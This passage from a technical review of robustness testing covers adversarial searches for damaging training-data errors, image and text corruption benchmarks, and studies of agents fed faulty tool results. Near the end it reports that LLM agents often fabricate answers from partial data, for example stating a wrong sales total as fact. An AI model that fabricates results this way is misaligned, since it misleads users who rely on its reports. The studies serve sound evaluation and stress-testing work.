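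In the lending example, arrows run to the observed repayment outcome *Y*\* from the actual outcome *Y*, the applicant's demographic group *D* and a noise variable *N*, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The template is:

*Y*\* = missing if *D* = *d*, *Y* = *y* and *N* ≤ *p*; otherwise *Y*\* = *Y*

Setting *d* to "minority", *y* to "reject" and *p* to 0.95 deletes 95% of the outcomes of rejected minority applicants and no others. The example treats rejection as one value of the repayment outcome. Suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants, of whom 1,000 belong to the minority, and it rejected 400 of those 1,000. The rule deletes about 380 outcomes, or 3.8% of the total. If the pipeline then discards records without an outcome, the minority's rejection rate in the remaining data falls from 40% to about 3%.

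The tester also sets a budget, a cap on the expected share of rows with an error. This share is the selected group's fraction of the table multiplied by the probability of an error within the group. With a 10% budget, SAVAGE could corrupt every row in a group that makes up 8% of the table, but at most half the rows in a group that makes up 20%. The tester can add other limits, such as ruling out error rates higher than any in the organisation's history.

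### The two-level search

A table with 20 columns has more than a million possible sets of columns, and each set allows many ranges and probabilities. To keep the search manageable, Zhu and colleagues fix the type of error in advance (missing values, wrong labels or selection bias) and damage only one column at a time. They use two nested searches. The outer one, a beam search, chooses the columns that define the affected group. The inner one uses Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding good settings when each trial takes a lot of computation, to choose the ranges and the error probability.

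1. Start with patterns that use a single column.
2. For each pattern, try a series of parameter settings. Each trial corrupts the training data, runs the whole pipeline and records the score.
3. Keep the few patterns with the lowest scores. These form the beam.
4. Extend each of them by one more column, in every possible way, and return to step 2.
5. Stop when a round brings no further damage or the patterns reach a maximum length.

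If occupation is among the most harmful single columns, the next round combines it with age, with gender and with race. With ten columns, a beam of two patterns, three rounds and 50 trials per pattern, the search takes at most 2,200 pipeline runs, compared with 51,150 for trying all 1,023 sets of columns.

The inner search uses the Tree-structured Parzen Estimator. It first tries a few random settings and divides them into the most harmful and the rest. It then estimates the density of the harmful settings, *g*(*θ*), and of the others, *l*(*θ*), around each possible setting *θ*. The next trial uses the setting with the highest *g*(*θ*)/*l*(*θ*). For example, if deleting the incomes of people under 30 has done more harm than deleting those of people over 50, later trials concentrate on younger people.

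Zhu and colleagues also prune the outer search with two rules. The selection pattern must include the label, and it must include the damaged column itself, so that values are missing not at random. These rules save time, but they push the search towards patterns that some testers will find hard to believe.

### Why the pipeline can stay a black box

SAVAGE uses only the final score of each run, so the pipeline can include any step, such as imputation (filling gaps with estimates) or outlier removal. Many poisoning attacks instead calculate their changes from the model's gradients, which they can't do through a step that deletes rows.

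A cleaning step can introduce weaknesses of its own. In all the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, filling gaps with the column's median worked worse than using its mean, although the median is less sensitive to outliers. They attribute this to yes-or-no columns. Suppose 55 of 100 patients are smokers, recorded as 1, and the entries of 11 smokers go missing. Of the 89 values left, 44 are ones and 45 are zeros, so the median changes from 1 to 0 and the pipeline records all 11 smokers as non-smokers. The mean only falls from 0.55 to 0.49.

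*Still More Shades of Null* (Khan, Herasymuk and colleagues, 2024) used an evaluation suite called Shades-of-Null to compare 15 ways of handling missing values in 29,736 pipelines. On one diabetes dataset, the methods ranged from almost always wrong to almost always right in restoring missing categories, yet the models trained on the results performed about equally well. Testing the imputation method by itself would not have been enough there, because the accuracy of the restored values was a poor guide to the accuracy of the predictions.

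Running a whole pipeline thousands of times is slow, so Zhu and colleagues often search for the columns with a faster cleaning method, then tune only the parameters on the slower one. On 30,000 mortgage applications, this two-stage search took about 24 minutes for Diffprep, the slowest tool, compared with more than three hours for a direct search. For two other tools, the two methods gave AUCs within 0.01 of each other.

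### A searched pattern against hand-written ones

Khan and colleagues chose columns that were related to the label and that people might plausibly leave blank, then made values more likely to be missing for some groups than for others. In one diabetes scenario, the entry for family history is missing for 25% of patients who have such a history and 5% of those who do not. In another, the entry is missing twice as often for women as for men.

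Under these patterns, most imputation methods looked safe. With half the training values missing, a random forest (a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees) usually lost only about 5% of its F1 score on the diabetes data. Discarding incomplete records instead of imputing values lowered the score by about 10%.

Zhu and colleagues ran SAVAGE on the same dataset, with about 900 patients. Missing values in the training data followed either a hand-written pattern or the one SAVAGE found, while those in the test data were completely random.

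| Error budget | F1, Shades-of-Null pattern | F1, SAVAGE pattern |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean data) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 30% | 0.87 | 0.36 |

None of the five hand-written patterns tested brought F1 below 0.86. SAVAGE deleted values for patients who had type 2 diabetes, no family history of it and at most two pregnancies.

Such a pattern can mislead a model. Suppose 40 of 100 patients with no family history have diabetes, and the family-history entry is missing for 36 of those 40. Only four of the 64 remaining "no" entries then belong to diabetics, so the apparent risk drops from 40% to about 6%. Unless the imputation restores the lost entries, the model learns that patients without a family history rarely have diabetes, and it misses many who do.

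Structure alone does not make errors dangerous. Chandler and colleagues tested a cleaning program that predicts each cell from the others and flags implausible values. It found about 65% of the errors whether they were random, depended on another column, or depended on the affected value. A tester who switches from random errors to an arbitrary structured pattern may therefore see little change.

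### Comparison with poisoning attacks

Zhu and colleagues also compared SAVAGE with two gradient-based poisoning methods, Back Gradient and Gradient Cancelling, on the Adult income data. They limited SAVAGE to missing values, which generally did less harm than its other types of error. They ran all the corrupted datasets through BoostClean, an automatic cleaning tool. The section on random, structured and adversarial damage gave some of the logistic regression results; the fuller table also shows AUC for a small neural network.

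| Model and method | 10% corrupted | 30% corrupted | 50% corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, worst of 100 random attempts | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Logistic regression, Back Gradient | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Logistic regression, Gradient Cancelling | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Logistic regression, SAVAGE | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Neural network, worst of 100 random attempts | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
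| Neural network, Back Gradient | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Neural network, Gradient Cancelling | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Neural network, SAVAGE | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

SAVAGE's advantage is clearest at low budgets and on the neural network. At a 50% budget, the three methods do about equally well against logistic regression. The comparison also favors SAVAGE because SAVAGE evaluates each pattern by the score after cleaning with BoostClean, which the gradient methods cannot take into account. The results are good evidence that poisoning attacks are a poor substitute for a stress test of a tabular pipeline, but weaker evidence about which method would do more harm to a model trained without cleaning.

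Zhu and colleagues also compared SAVAGE with the subpopulation attack, an existing method that harms a chosen group by adding mislabelled records to it. They picked 20 groups at random from the Adult dataset and allowed both methods the same number of label errors. In more than 90% of cases, SAVAGE lowered the group's AUC by more than twice as much as the subpopulation attack did. SAVAGE could place its errors anywhere, and the most harmful place was sometimes outside the group. A hospital that worries about its predictions for older patients should therefore also test how errors in younger patients' records affect those predictions.

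### Damage to cleaning tools, fair models and prediction intervals

The broadest experiments covered four simple imputation methods and four automated cleaning tools. With most of these, the AUC of logistic regression fell by more than 0.05 when fewer than 10% of the values in a single column were missing. When 30% were missing, it usually fell by more than 0.15. AUC fell less on a dataset of police stops, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to its lack of strongly predictive columns.

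Selection bias and wrong labels did more damage than missing values. On data about employee resignations, a 25% budget for either one pushed every cleaning tool below an AUC of 0.45, about as low as with 50% missing values. The gap between the best and worst cleaning methods also varied by model. On Adult with 30% missing values, it was 0.1 for random forests, 0.2 for single decision trees and 0.3 for neural networks. This fits the results for image classifiers, where voting also made models more resilient.

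Debiasing methods are meant to make a model treat groups equally. Zhu and colleagues measured unfairness as the difference between groups in the share of actual high earners whom the model identifies. They ran SAVAGE with a 10% budget to increase that difference. The table also shows the effect on F1, which was 0.555 for plain logistic regression on clean data and at least 0.471 for the debiasing methods.

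| Method | F1, label errors | Unfairness, label errors | F1, selection bias | Unfairness, selection bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Reweighing | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Learning Fair Representations | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Fair Sampler (built for label errors) | 0.20 | 0.06 | – | – |
| Fair Shift (built for shifting correlations) | – | – | 0.35 | 0.13 |

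Reweighing, which gives some training records more influence than others, made the model less fair than doing nothing. With Learning Fair Representations, the model had an F1 of 0.01 and identified hardly any high earners in either group, which is why it appears almost perfectly fair. The two specialised methods, Fair Sampler and Fair Shift, reduced unfairness. Compared with no debiasing, Fair Sampler lowered F1 considerably, while Fair Shift lowered it by only 0.03.

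Conformal prediction gives a range for each prediction and guarantees, under certain assumptions, that the range contains the true value with a chosen probability. Zhu and colleagues used SAVAGE to attack this guarantee on a dataset of 442 diabetes patients, with a budget of 30% missing values in one column. They measured coverage, the share of ranges that contained the true value. With a 95% target, coverage fell from 96.2% to 91.7% for the standard method and from 95% to 89% for a variant designed for missing values. With an 80% target, it fell from 80% to 70.8% for the standard method and from 81.6% to 73.5% for the variant. The variant assumes that whether a value is missing does not depend on the outcome, given the other information, and SAVAGE's missing values broke that assumption.

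The falls in coverage are less certain than the collapses in AUC. Coverage had a standard deviation of one to five percentage points across runs, so a search that keeps the lowest of many scores would show some loss of coverage even if the gaps had no effect.

### What each part of the search contributes

To test the beam search, Zhu and colleagues replaced it with 100 randomly chosen dependency graphs and kept the inner search. With a 50% budget on Adult, AUCs ranged from 0.61 to 0.81 with the random graphs, depending on the cleaning method, and from 0.32 to 0.67 with the beam search. In a separate test of the inner search, the Parzen estimator found parameters that did more harm than those found by random trials, especially for the most damaging graphs.

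They explain the first result by the vast number of possible graphs. But they list Adult as having only three columns, which would allow fewer than 50 graphs for missing values, so 100 random draws should have covered most of them. The public version of Adult has 14 attributes, so the three may be a misprint. If three is correct, something else must explain why the random search failed. A model with only three inputs would also have few others to rely on when one is corrupted, so the damage on Adult may be greater than on a table with more columns.

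The employee data support the explanation better. Zhu and colleagues tried all 5,619 possible graphs for missing values on that dataset, with H2O as the cleaning tool, and only 16 lowered AUC by 0.24 or more. A random sample of 100 graphs would include at least one of those 16 about a quarter of the time.

### How plausible are the worst patterns?

The most serious objection to the method is that its strongest patterns depend on the label. Shades-of-Null's patterns for the diabetes data do not use the label, so part of the gap between F1 scores of 0.87 and 0.36 comes from allowing SAVAGE to introduce errors that depend on the label.

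Zhu and colleagues reply that gaps that depend on the label are "a realistic setting that needs to be tested". They cite loan records that lack repayment histories for the borrowers most likely to default. Doctors likewise order fewer laboratory tests for patients marked as low risk. Zhu and colleagues also stress that "adversarial" here does not mean rare or extreme. SAVAGE prints its pattern as a short list of conditions, so the user can reject an unrealistic pattern and run the search again.

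These examples show that missing values can depend on the outcome, but each pattern needs its own explanation. Part of the diabetes pattern might arise if clinic staff wrote down family history only when there was something to report. The limit of two pregnancies is harder to explain, particularly because it presumably includes all the men. Gaps in a new patient's record can't depend directly on a diagnosis that nobody has made yet. Label-dependent gaps are therefore mainly a risk for historical training data, which people often fill in or correct once they know the outcome.

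In the exhaustive search on the employee data, 1,769 graphs included both the label and the damaged column, as the pruning rules require. Of these, 29% lowered AUC by at least 0.08, compared with under 6% of the 3,850 graphs that lacked one or both. The 16 most harmful graphs all satisfied the rules. But the rules also removed 76 graphs that lowered AUC by between 0.16 and 0.24, so a tester who finds label-dependent errors implausible still has reason to search without the rules. Searching both with and without the rules shows how much of the damage depends on label-dependent errors.

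It makes sense to let the user decide which corruptions are plausible, because that depends on facts a program doesn't have, such as how a particular hospital fills in its forms. *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance* (2026) similarly requires that the mechanism for degrading data be "contextually credible". Khan and colleagues illustrate why context matters with age discrimination, which tends to hurt older applicants in hiring but younger ones in lending.

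Developers may reject whichever patterns make their system look bad, so they should write down the limits of plausible corruption before the first run and record every pattern they reject, with the reason. An audit of a sample of records can provide some evidence of what is plausible. MechDetect, for instance, can check whether past errors depended on the affected value, though it misclassified more than a quarter of such errors in tests by Chandler and colleagues.

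### Searching on the test set

SAVAGE chooses its patterns by their scores on the test set, then reports those same scores, so the result may reflect quirks of that test set. Suppose a search tries 1,000 harmless settings whose scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.02. The lowest score will be about 0.06 below the average and will look like a weakness. To save time, Zhu and colleagues also judge each setting from a single corrupted copy of the data, although they say they aim to minimise the average score over many copies. This makes the problem worse.

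Random variation of this size cannot explain a fall from 0.95 to 0.36. A test on 3.2 million mortgage applications also suggests that the patterns are real. Zhu and colleagues searched a 1% sample and applied the resulting patterns to the full dataset, where the models' AUCs closely matched those on the sample. Some patterns lowered AUC by more than 0.15. Chance could explain smaller effects, so for those it is safer to search on a validation set, corrupt the training data several more times with the chosen pattern, and report the average score on test data that the search never used.

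### Later work

Two papers from 2026 inject structured corruption without searching for the worst case. *QuAIL* (2026), which concerns training models to tolerate corrupted data, sets its patterns by hand. It deletes extreme numbers more often than ordinary ones, with probability

min(0.5, *p* × |*x* − median| / (2 × IQR))

where IQR is the interquartile range and *p* controls the amount of corruption. If *p* is 0.2, a value two interquartile ranges from the median has a 20% chance of going missing, and a value at the median has none. SAVAGE's conditions have sharp edges, so that a patient with two pregnancies is affected and one with three is not. A gradual rule like this one is often easier to believe, and a search could tune its parameters in the same way.

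*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) puts wrong labels only in minority subgroups, at rates of up to 60%. With two classes, scattered errors no longer cancel out at that rate. The paper describes this noise as "previously overlooked", although Zhu and colleagues had already searched for label errors concentrated in particular groups. Its results support testing for concentrated errors, but it does not test whether SAVAGE finds the worst ones.

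### When the search finds nothing harmful

The search proves only that the worst case within the tester's limits is at least as bad as the worst pattern it finds, so failing to find a harmful pattern does not prove that the pipeline is safe. The beam search can miss a pattern that needs two columns together, because it drops a column that does little harm alone. The inner search may run out of trials before it reaches the harmful settings. The search that Zhu and colleagues ran covers one type of error in one column, so it would miss damage that requires both missing incomes and wrong labels. Their statement that the approach can "ensure the user" of robustness to realistic worst-case errors is therefore too strong.

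A negative result is more informative if the tester first checks that the search works. The tester can take a pattern known to harm a similar pipeline and see whether the search finds it, or something worse, without being given the pattern. For a small table, the tester can try every set of columns, as Zhu and colleagues did with the employee data. This removes the risk that the beam search will miss a harmful set of columns, but the inner search could still miss a harmful pattern.

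A tester can instead sample patterns at random from a defined set. If 300 sampled patterns all prove harmless, the tester can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the set is harmful. But the 16 worst patterns in the employee data made up only 0.3% of the total, so a sample of 300 could easily have missed them all.

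## How to test a trained model on noisy and degraded inputs

Testing a trained model on faulty inputs takes little compute, because the tester trains the model once and can then run it on many damaged copies of the test set. For an ordinary classifier, the effect of a fault is also easier to isolate than with faults in the training data, because a trained model normally gives the same answer to the same image every time, so a changed answer can be attributed to the damage.

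### ImageNet-C and corruption error

Most tests of image models on degraded inputs follow the pattern of ImageNet-C. To build it, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation images, covering noise, blur, weather and digital faults such as JPEG compression. Each corruption has five severities, which gives 75 damaged versions of every image. There is some random variation within each severity, so each image gets its own pattern of fog, for example. The protocol discourages training on these corruptions because the benchmark is meant to measure how well a model handles types of damage that were not in its training data.

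Some corruptions are much harder than others, and a plain average of error rates would hide this. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a model's errors by those of a baseline, AlexNet. If *E*(*s*, *c*) is the model's error rate under corruption *c* at severity *s*, and *B*(*s*, *c*) is AlexNet's, the corruption error is:

CE(*c*) = Σₛ *E*(*s*, *c*) / Σₛ *B*(*s*, *c*)

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over the 15 corruptions, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. The invented figures below show the calculation for fog.

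| | Clean | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum of 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline's error rate | 44% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 350 |
| New model's error rate | 24% | 30% | 38% | 48% | 60% | 74% | 250 |

The corruption error is 250/350, or 71%. The new model was already 20 points better on clean images, which accounts for the whole improvement. The relative corruption error removes this advantage by subtracting each model's clean error rate from each of its five error rates before dividing. The result is (250 − 120)/(350 − 220), or 100%, because fog adds the same total number of points to both models' error rates.

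Hendrycks and Dietterich found a similar pattern in real networks. ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7, but the ResNets were almost no better than AlexNet on the relative measure. Most of the apparent gain in robustness came from higher accuracy on clean images.

They also built ImageNet-P, which consists of short sequences in which an image changes slightly from frame to frame, for instance by tilting. Its main measure, the flip probability, is the share of pairs of consecutive frames on which the model's answer changes. For example, three changes across 31 frames, or 30 pairs, give a flip probability of 10%. The calculation needs no correct labels, so a tester could also apply it to video from a working camera.

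### Whether ImageNet-C still separates models

Scores have improved greatly since 2019. *DINOv3* (2025) compares large image encoders (networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers) by freezing each one and training a simple classifier on its output.

| Encoder | Accuracy on clean images | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 19.6 |
| PEcore | 89.3% | 22.7 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 24.1 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 30.0 |
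| EVA-CLIP | 87.9% | 33.0 |
| Franca | 84.8% | 40.0 |

The benchmark still separates these models. PEcore and SigLIP 2 differ by 0.2 points on clean images but by 7.3 on mCE. The pattern of progress has also changed since ResNet-50, which makes 55% as many errors as AlexNet on clean images but 77% as many on damaged ones. DINOv3 makes 27% as many errors as AlexNet on clean images and 20% as many on damaged ones, so its lead grows as the images get worse.

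A good score on ImageNet-C is now harder to interpret. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that image collections from the web already contain many blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures, so a model trained on one may do well because it has seen the same faults before. They designed six distortions that hardly ever occur online, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with stickers, and applied them to photographs from 16 broad classes.

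The scores of nine models trained on web images had a standard deviation of about 27 points on LAION-C, compared with about 10 on other common robustness benchmarks. The models' scores levelled off on a version of ImageNet-C reduced to the same 16 classes. Sorting images into 16 classes is easier than sorting them into 1,000, which may be why the full ImageNet-C still shows the differences in the table above.

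Li and colleagues also checked that their distortions had not destroyed the images. They trained one large model on distorted examples, and its accuracy rose from 25% to 67% on the stickers and from 51% to 94% on an effect that redraws the image as bent vertical lines. The distorted images therefore still held enough information for a model to classify many more of them correctly. Any tester who increases the severity needs a similar check, because missing an object that is no longer visible does not show a weakness in the model.

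A model's prior exposure to blur is not a problem for a company choosing a camera system. It does matter to researchers who want to know how the model will handle unforeseen faults, because a low mCE is now weak evidence that it will handle them well.

### Four object detectors and the problem of severity

Nurminen and colleagues used dpEmu to compare the object detectors Faster R-CNN, Mask R-CNN, RetinaNet and YOLOv3. They damaged 5,000 test photographs from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes, and left the training images clean. They scored the detectors by mAP-50, which reflects both missed objects and false alarms. A detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the true one by at least half.

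Mask R-CNN was the most accurate at every level of blur, rain and snow, and Faster R-CNN lost accuracy more quickly than Mask R-CNN as rain increased. RetinaNet started in third place but overtook both as image resolution fell. Nurminen and colleagues call these results tentative, and a different set of photographs might change the resolution at which RetinaNet overtakes the other two.

The resolution filter replaces the pixel in row *y* and column *x* with the one in row *k*⌊*y*/*k*⌋ and column *k*⌊*x*/*k*⌋, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With *k* = 4, each 4 × 4 block takes the colour of its top-left pixel. The blur setting is a standard deviation, so a blur of 4 is not equivalent to a block size of 4. If one fault's curve falls faster than the other's on a graph, that does not show that the fault is worse.

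Faults can be matched by their effects, for example by pairing the blur and the block size that each lower a detector's score by 10 points, but the match would hold for only that detector. A block size that lowers Mask R-CNN's score by 10 points must lower RetinaNet's by less, because RetinaNet overtook Mask R-CNN.

ImageNet-C grades each type of corruption from 1 to 5, but the same level is not equally severe across types. In *SwordBench* (2026), CLIP, a widely used image model, visibly lost accuracy from level 3 under Gaussian noise but only from level 4 under shot noise, the graininess of pictures taken in low light. *SwordBench* leaves out level 5 because it often hides the object.

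How damaged a picture looks is also a poor guide to how much it will harm a model's accuracy. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images, under 133 kinds and levels of damage. Averaged over nine models, a severe loss of brightness lowered accuracy on one set of questions by 1.6 points, while a mild frosted-glass blur that a person might barely notice lowered it by 8.1. Turning the picture upside down did more harm than 39 of the 42 graded corruptions at their highest level. The worst faults, which involved resampling or stretching the image, lowered accuracy by up to 34 points.

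The study partly addresses this by also asking the questions without an image, which shows how much a model can guess from the text. Molmo2-8B scored 88.4% with clean images and 40% without any, so the images added 48.4 points. The corruption that hurt it most lowered its score by 33.9 points, or 70% of that gain. Expressing losses as a share of the gain puts the harm from different faults on a common scale, but the tester still has to decide which levels of each fault are likely.

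### Jenga and damaged tables

Faults in the tabular data that reaches a deployed model often come from someone else's code. *Jenga* describes a programmer who filled in missing ages with zeros, so the model treated those customers as toddlers. The library of the same name tests how such faults affect a model by training it on clean data and then repeatedly corrupting the serving data, the records for which the deployed model makes predictions. Its faults include swapping values between two columns, multiplying numbers by 10, 100 or 1,000, and replacing letters with wrongly encoded ones. A tester can make any of these faults occur at random or depend on another column or on the affected value.

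Jenga's developers first tested missing values on a logistic regression that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They removed between 1% and 99% of the values in a column and compared three ways of filling the gaps: a placeholder, the most common value, and a neural network that predicts the missing entry. None of the three was best in every case. Gaps in the type of employer had almost no effect on the model's performance, while gaps in education clearly reduced it and gaps in marital status reduced it most.

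The Jenga paper concludes that a model needs rules to screen incoming data, and it describes a stress test for such rules. In its example, a model predicts whether shoppers found a video-game review helpful. A Google tool, TensorFlow Data Validation, inferred the rules from the training data, such as that every review must have a star rating and that the rating must be a whole number. Jenga then produced 250 random corruptions. It counted a corruption as harmful if the model's AUC fell by more than 3% from its value of 0.79 on clean data.

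| | Rules raised an alarm | Rules raised no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful corruption | 88 | 48 |
| Harmless corruption | 39 | 75 |

The paper gives three of these counts, and subtracting them from the 250 leaves the 48 missed corruptions. The rules missed about 35% of the harmful corruptions. The missed ones included star ratings multiplied by 10 or more, because the tool had set no upper limit, and garbled text in the reviews, for which it had created no rules. A developer can add the missing rules and run the test again.

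The rules caught random noise in the star ratings only because adding noise turned whole numbers into decimals. If customers clicked on the wrong star, the ratings would still be whole numbers and the rules would miss the errors. The noise also has a standard deviation of between 2 and 5 in any column, which is enormous for a five-star rating but negligible for an annual income. A good detection rate in such a test may therefore depend more on how the noise was injected than on how well the rules work.

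### Sensor drift and gaps in time series

Nurminen and colleagues also used dpEmu to test how well an LSTM, a neural network for sequences, forecasts from measurements with arbitrary errors, steady drift or gaps. The order of the readings matters in such data, so a fault model has to specify how the fault develops over time as well as how many readings it affects.

The simplest drift adds an error that grows at a constant rate *d* from a starting time *t*₀, so the sensor reports *x*(*t*) + *d*(*t* − *t*₀) instead of the true value *x*(*t*). A thermometer that drifts by 0.01 °C an hour is wrong by 7.2 °C after 30 days. Each reading looks plausible beside the one before it, so a check for sudden jumps won't catch the fault. The drift will barely affect a model that uses only hourly changes in temperature, but a model that compares the temperature with a fixed limit will eventually fail.

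Testers should compare each forecast with the original, undamaged series. If they compare it with the drifting sensor's next reading, the forecast and the reading contain almost the same error, so the model seems accurate despite the damage.

The effect of missing data depends on how the gaps are arranged as well as how many readings are lost. Suppose a temperature sensor takes 720 hourly readings in a month, 10% are missing, and the model needs the previous 24 hours for each forecast. If the gaps are scattered at random, only 8% of the 24-hour windows are complete, but most gaps last one hour and are easy to fill from neighbouring readings. If the connection fails once for 72 hours, 86% of the windows are complete, but some of the others contain no readings at all. Filling that outage with a straight line would remove three daily cycles of warming and cooling. Scattered gaps therefore mainly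 test the filling method, while a long outage tests whether the system detects that it has no recent data.

### Typing and text-recognition errors

Language models receive most of their input from people, who make typing mistakes. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) present MulTypo, a generator that imitates these mistakes in 12 languages. It replaces a letter with one from a neighbouring key, adds or drops a letter, or swaps two letters typed with different hands. Longer words receive more errors. The error rate is the number of typing errors divided by the number of words, and the experiments used rates of 10%, 40% and 70%.

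Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open models, damaging the questions but not the instructions. The loss in performance depended on the task. At a damage rate of 10%, the Qwen models fell from just over 50% to about 45% on multiple-choice reading questions, but hardly changed when they had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On mathematical word problems, they fell from about 40% to about 27% at the highest damage rate. A misread word has more chances to cause an error in problems that take several steps.

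MulTypo does not alter numbers, whether written as digits or words, because a typing error in a number changes the correct answer. *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026) combines MulTypo with phrasing typical of people who learned English as a second language. It treats the 70% rate as a severe stress test, not as everyday typing, and warns that errors at the higher rates may still make essential details of the task unrecoverable.

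Faults can also occur in the documents a system consults. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection for relevant passages, and a language model answers from them. Many such collections come from scanned pages. *OCR Hinders RAG* (2024) injected two kinds of text-recognition error. Severe errors in the words cut the performance of most search programs and language models by nearly 50%. Errors in formatting mainly affected questions about tables, formulas and charts, reducing search performance by up to 12.7% and answer performance by up to 9.1%.

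Damage to the collection affects both the search for passages and the language model's reading of them, so a tester should also measure each stage separately. To measure the harm to reading, the tester can give the model damaged copies of the right passages. To measure the harm to searching, the tester can search the damaged collection but give the model clean copies of whatever the search finds.

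### When an agent's tools return bad data

The scores in those experiments count correct answers but don't measure whether the model detected that anything was wrong. Detection matters more for an agent, a language model that works through a task by itself, calling tools such as a database or a booking service and using each result as input for its next step.

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured separately whether agents noticed a fault and whether they recovered from it. Six models carried out 24 multi-step tasks in simulated environments, such as a file system and a travel-booking service. In each faulty trial, one tool call went wrong and later calls worked normally. Three of the four fault types produced an error message. In the fourth, the tool returned a believable but wrong result, such as a number off by 20% to 60% or a list missing one item. Another language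 model, which did not know whether there had been a fault, judged from the agent's next message whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. A trial counted as recovered if it left the environment in the same state as a fault-free run.

| Fault | Agent treated the result as a problem | Same end state as a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
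| Tool no longer available | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Believable wrong result | 58.8% | 60.4% |

The first row is the fault-free baseline for the others. Agents complained about more than a quarter of the results that were fine, so part of the 58.8% probably reflects a general tendency to complain. Agents also vary from run to run, so two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Only the loss of a tool clearly reduced recovery below that rate.

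The last column measures only what the agent did to the environment, so wrong results may not be as harmless as they seem there. If an agent reads a wrong balance and reports it to the user, the environment doesn't change, so the trial still counts as recovered.

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) compared agents' final answers with the truth. They injected nine types of fault into 30 tasks involving real files, databases and web requests, and tested four agents in 2,100 runs with faults. They counted an answer as a fabrication if the agent stated a wrong or unsupported result as fact, and as an honest failure if it gave no result or reported that the data were unavailable. The table shows five of the nine faults.

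| Fault | Correct | Fabrication | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

A denied permission led to by far the fewest correct answers of these faults, but the agents usually admitted that they had failed, and a user can act on that. Partial data led to the most fabrications. In one case, an agent received only half of the sales records, added them up, and reported a total of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750.

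The 38.3% figure may be too low. The fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs in which it fired, for example because the result had only one row. If all the fabrications came from the other 223 runs, the rate there would be about 56%.

To check that the returned content caused the fabrications, Kaynar and colleagues kept the faulty call the same and changed only what it returned. Misleading partial data led to fabrications in 35.2% of runs, compared with 16% for a message that the data were unavailable. With no error message to make them suspicious, agents that received degraded data repeated the call more than once in only 9% of runs.

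Simple instructions did not solve this problem in either study. Kraishan asked two models to check briefly after every call whether the result was as expected. The models detected 59.6% of the believable wrong results with this instruction and 60.6% without it. Kaynar and colleagues told agents never to invent a value. The fabrication rate fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but it did not fall for partial data, where the agents did not detect that anything was missing.

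The evidence on reasoning is mixed. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped agents from writing out their reasoning, fabrications rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, while the share of correct answers stayed the same. Kraishan found that models that reason at length noticed faults at a rate 9.3 points lower than ordinary versions from the same family. The two findings are compatible because the ordinary versions could still comment on results as they went, so some deliberation may help a great deal and more may not. Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026, whose rates could be quite different.

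An agent may notice a fault and still give a wrong final answer. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026), which tests data-analysis agents with believable but false tool results, distinguishes several explanations for a wrong answer. The agent may have accepted the first result, checked it against a second source that was also wrong, or found the correct value and still drawn the wrong conclusion. Each problem needs a different fix, so testers should record the evidence the agent saw after the fault as well as its answer.

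### Do synthetic faults predict natural ones?

Almost all the faults in these experiments are artificial. The best direct evidence that this is acceptable comes from *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested many models trained to label every pixel of a street photograph. They used clear pictures with ImageNet-C's corruptions added at severity 3, and photographs taken at night and in real fog, rain and snow. Across the models, average performance on the artificial faults correlated at 0.76 with performance on the real ones, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

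The results for individual faults were much less even.

| Artificial fault | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, so a tester cannot assume that a filter is the best test for the condition it is named after. Darkening a daytime picture also leaves out much of what makes night driving difficult, such as headlights and glare.

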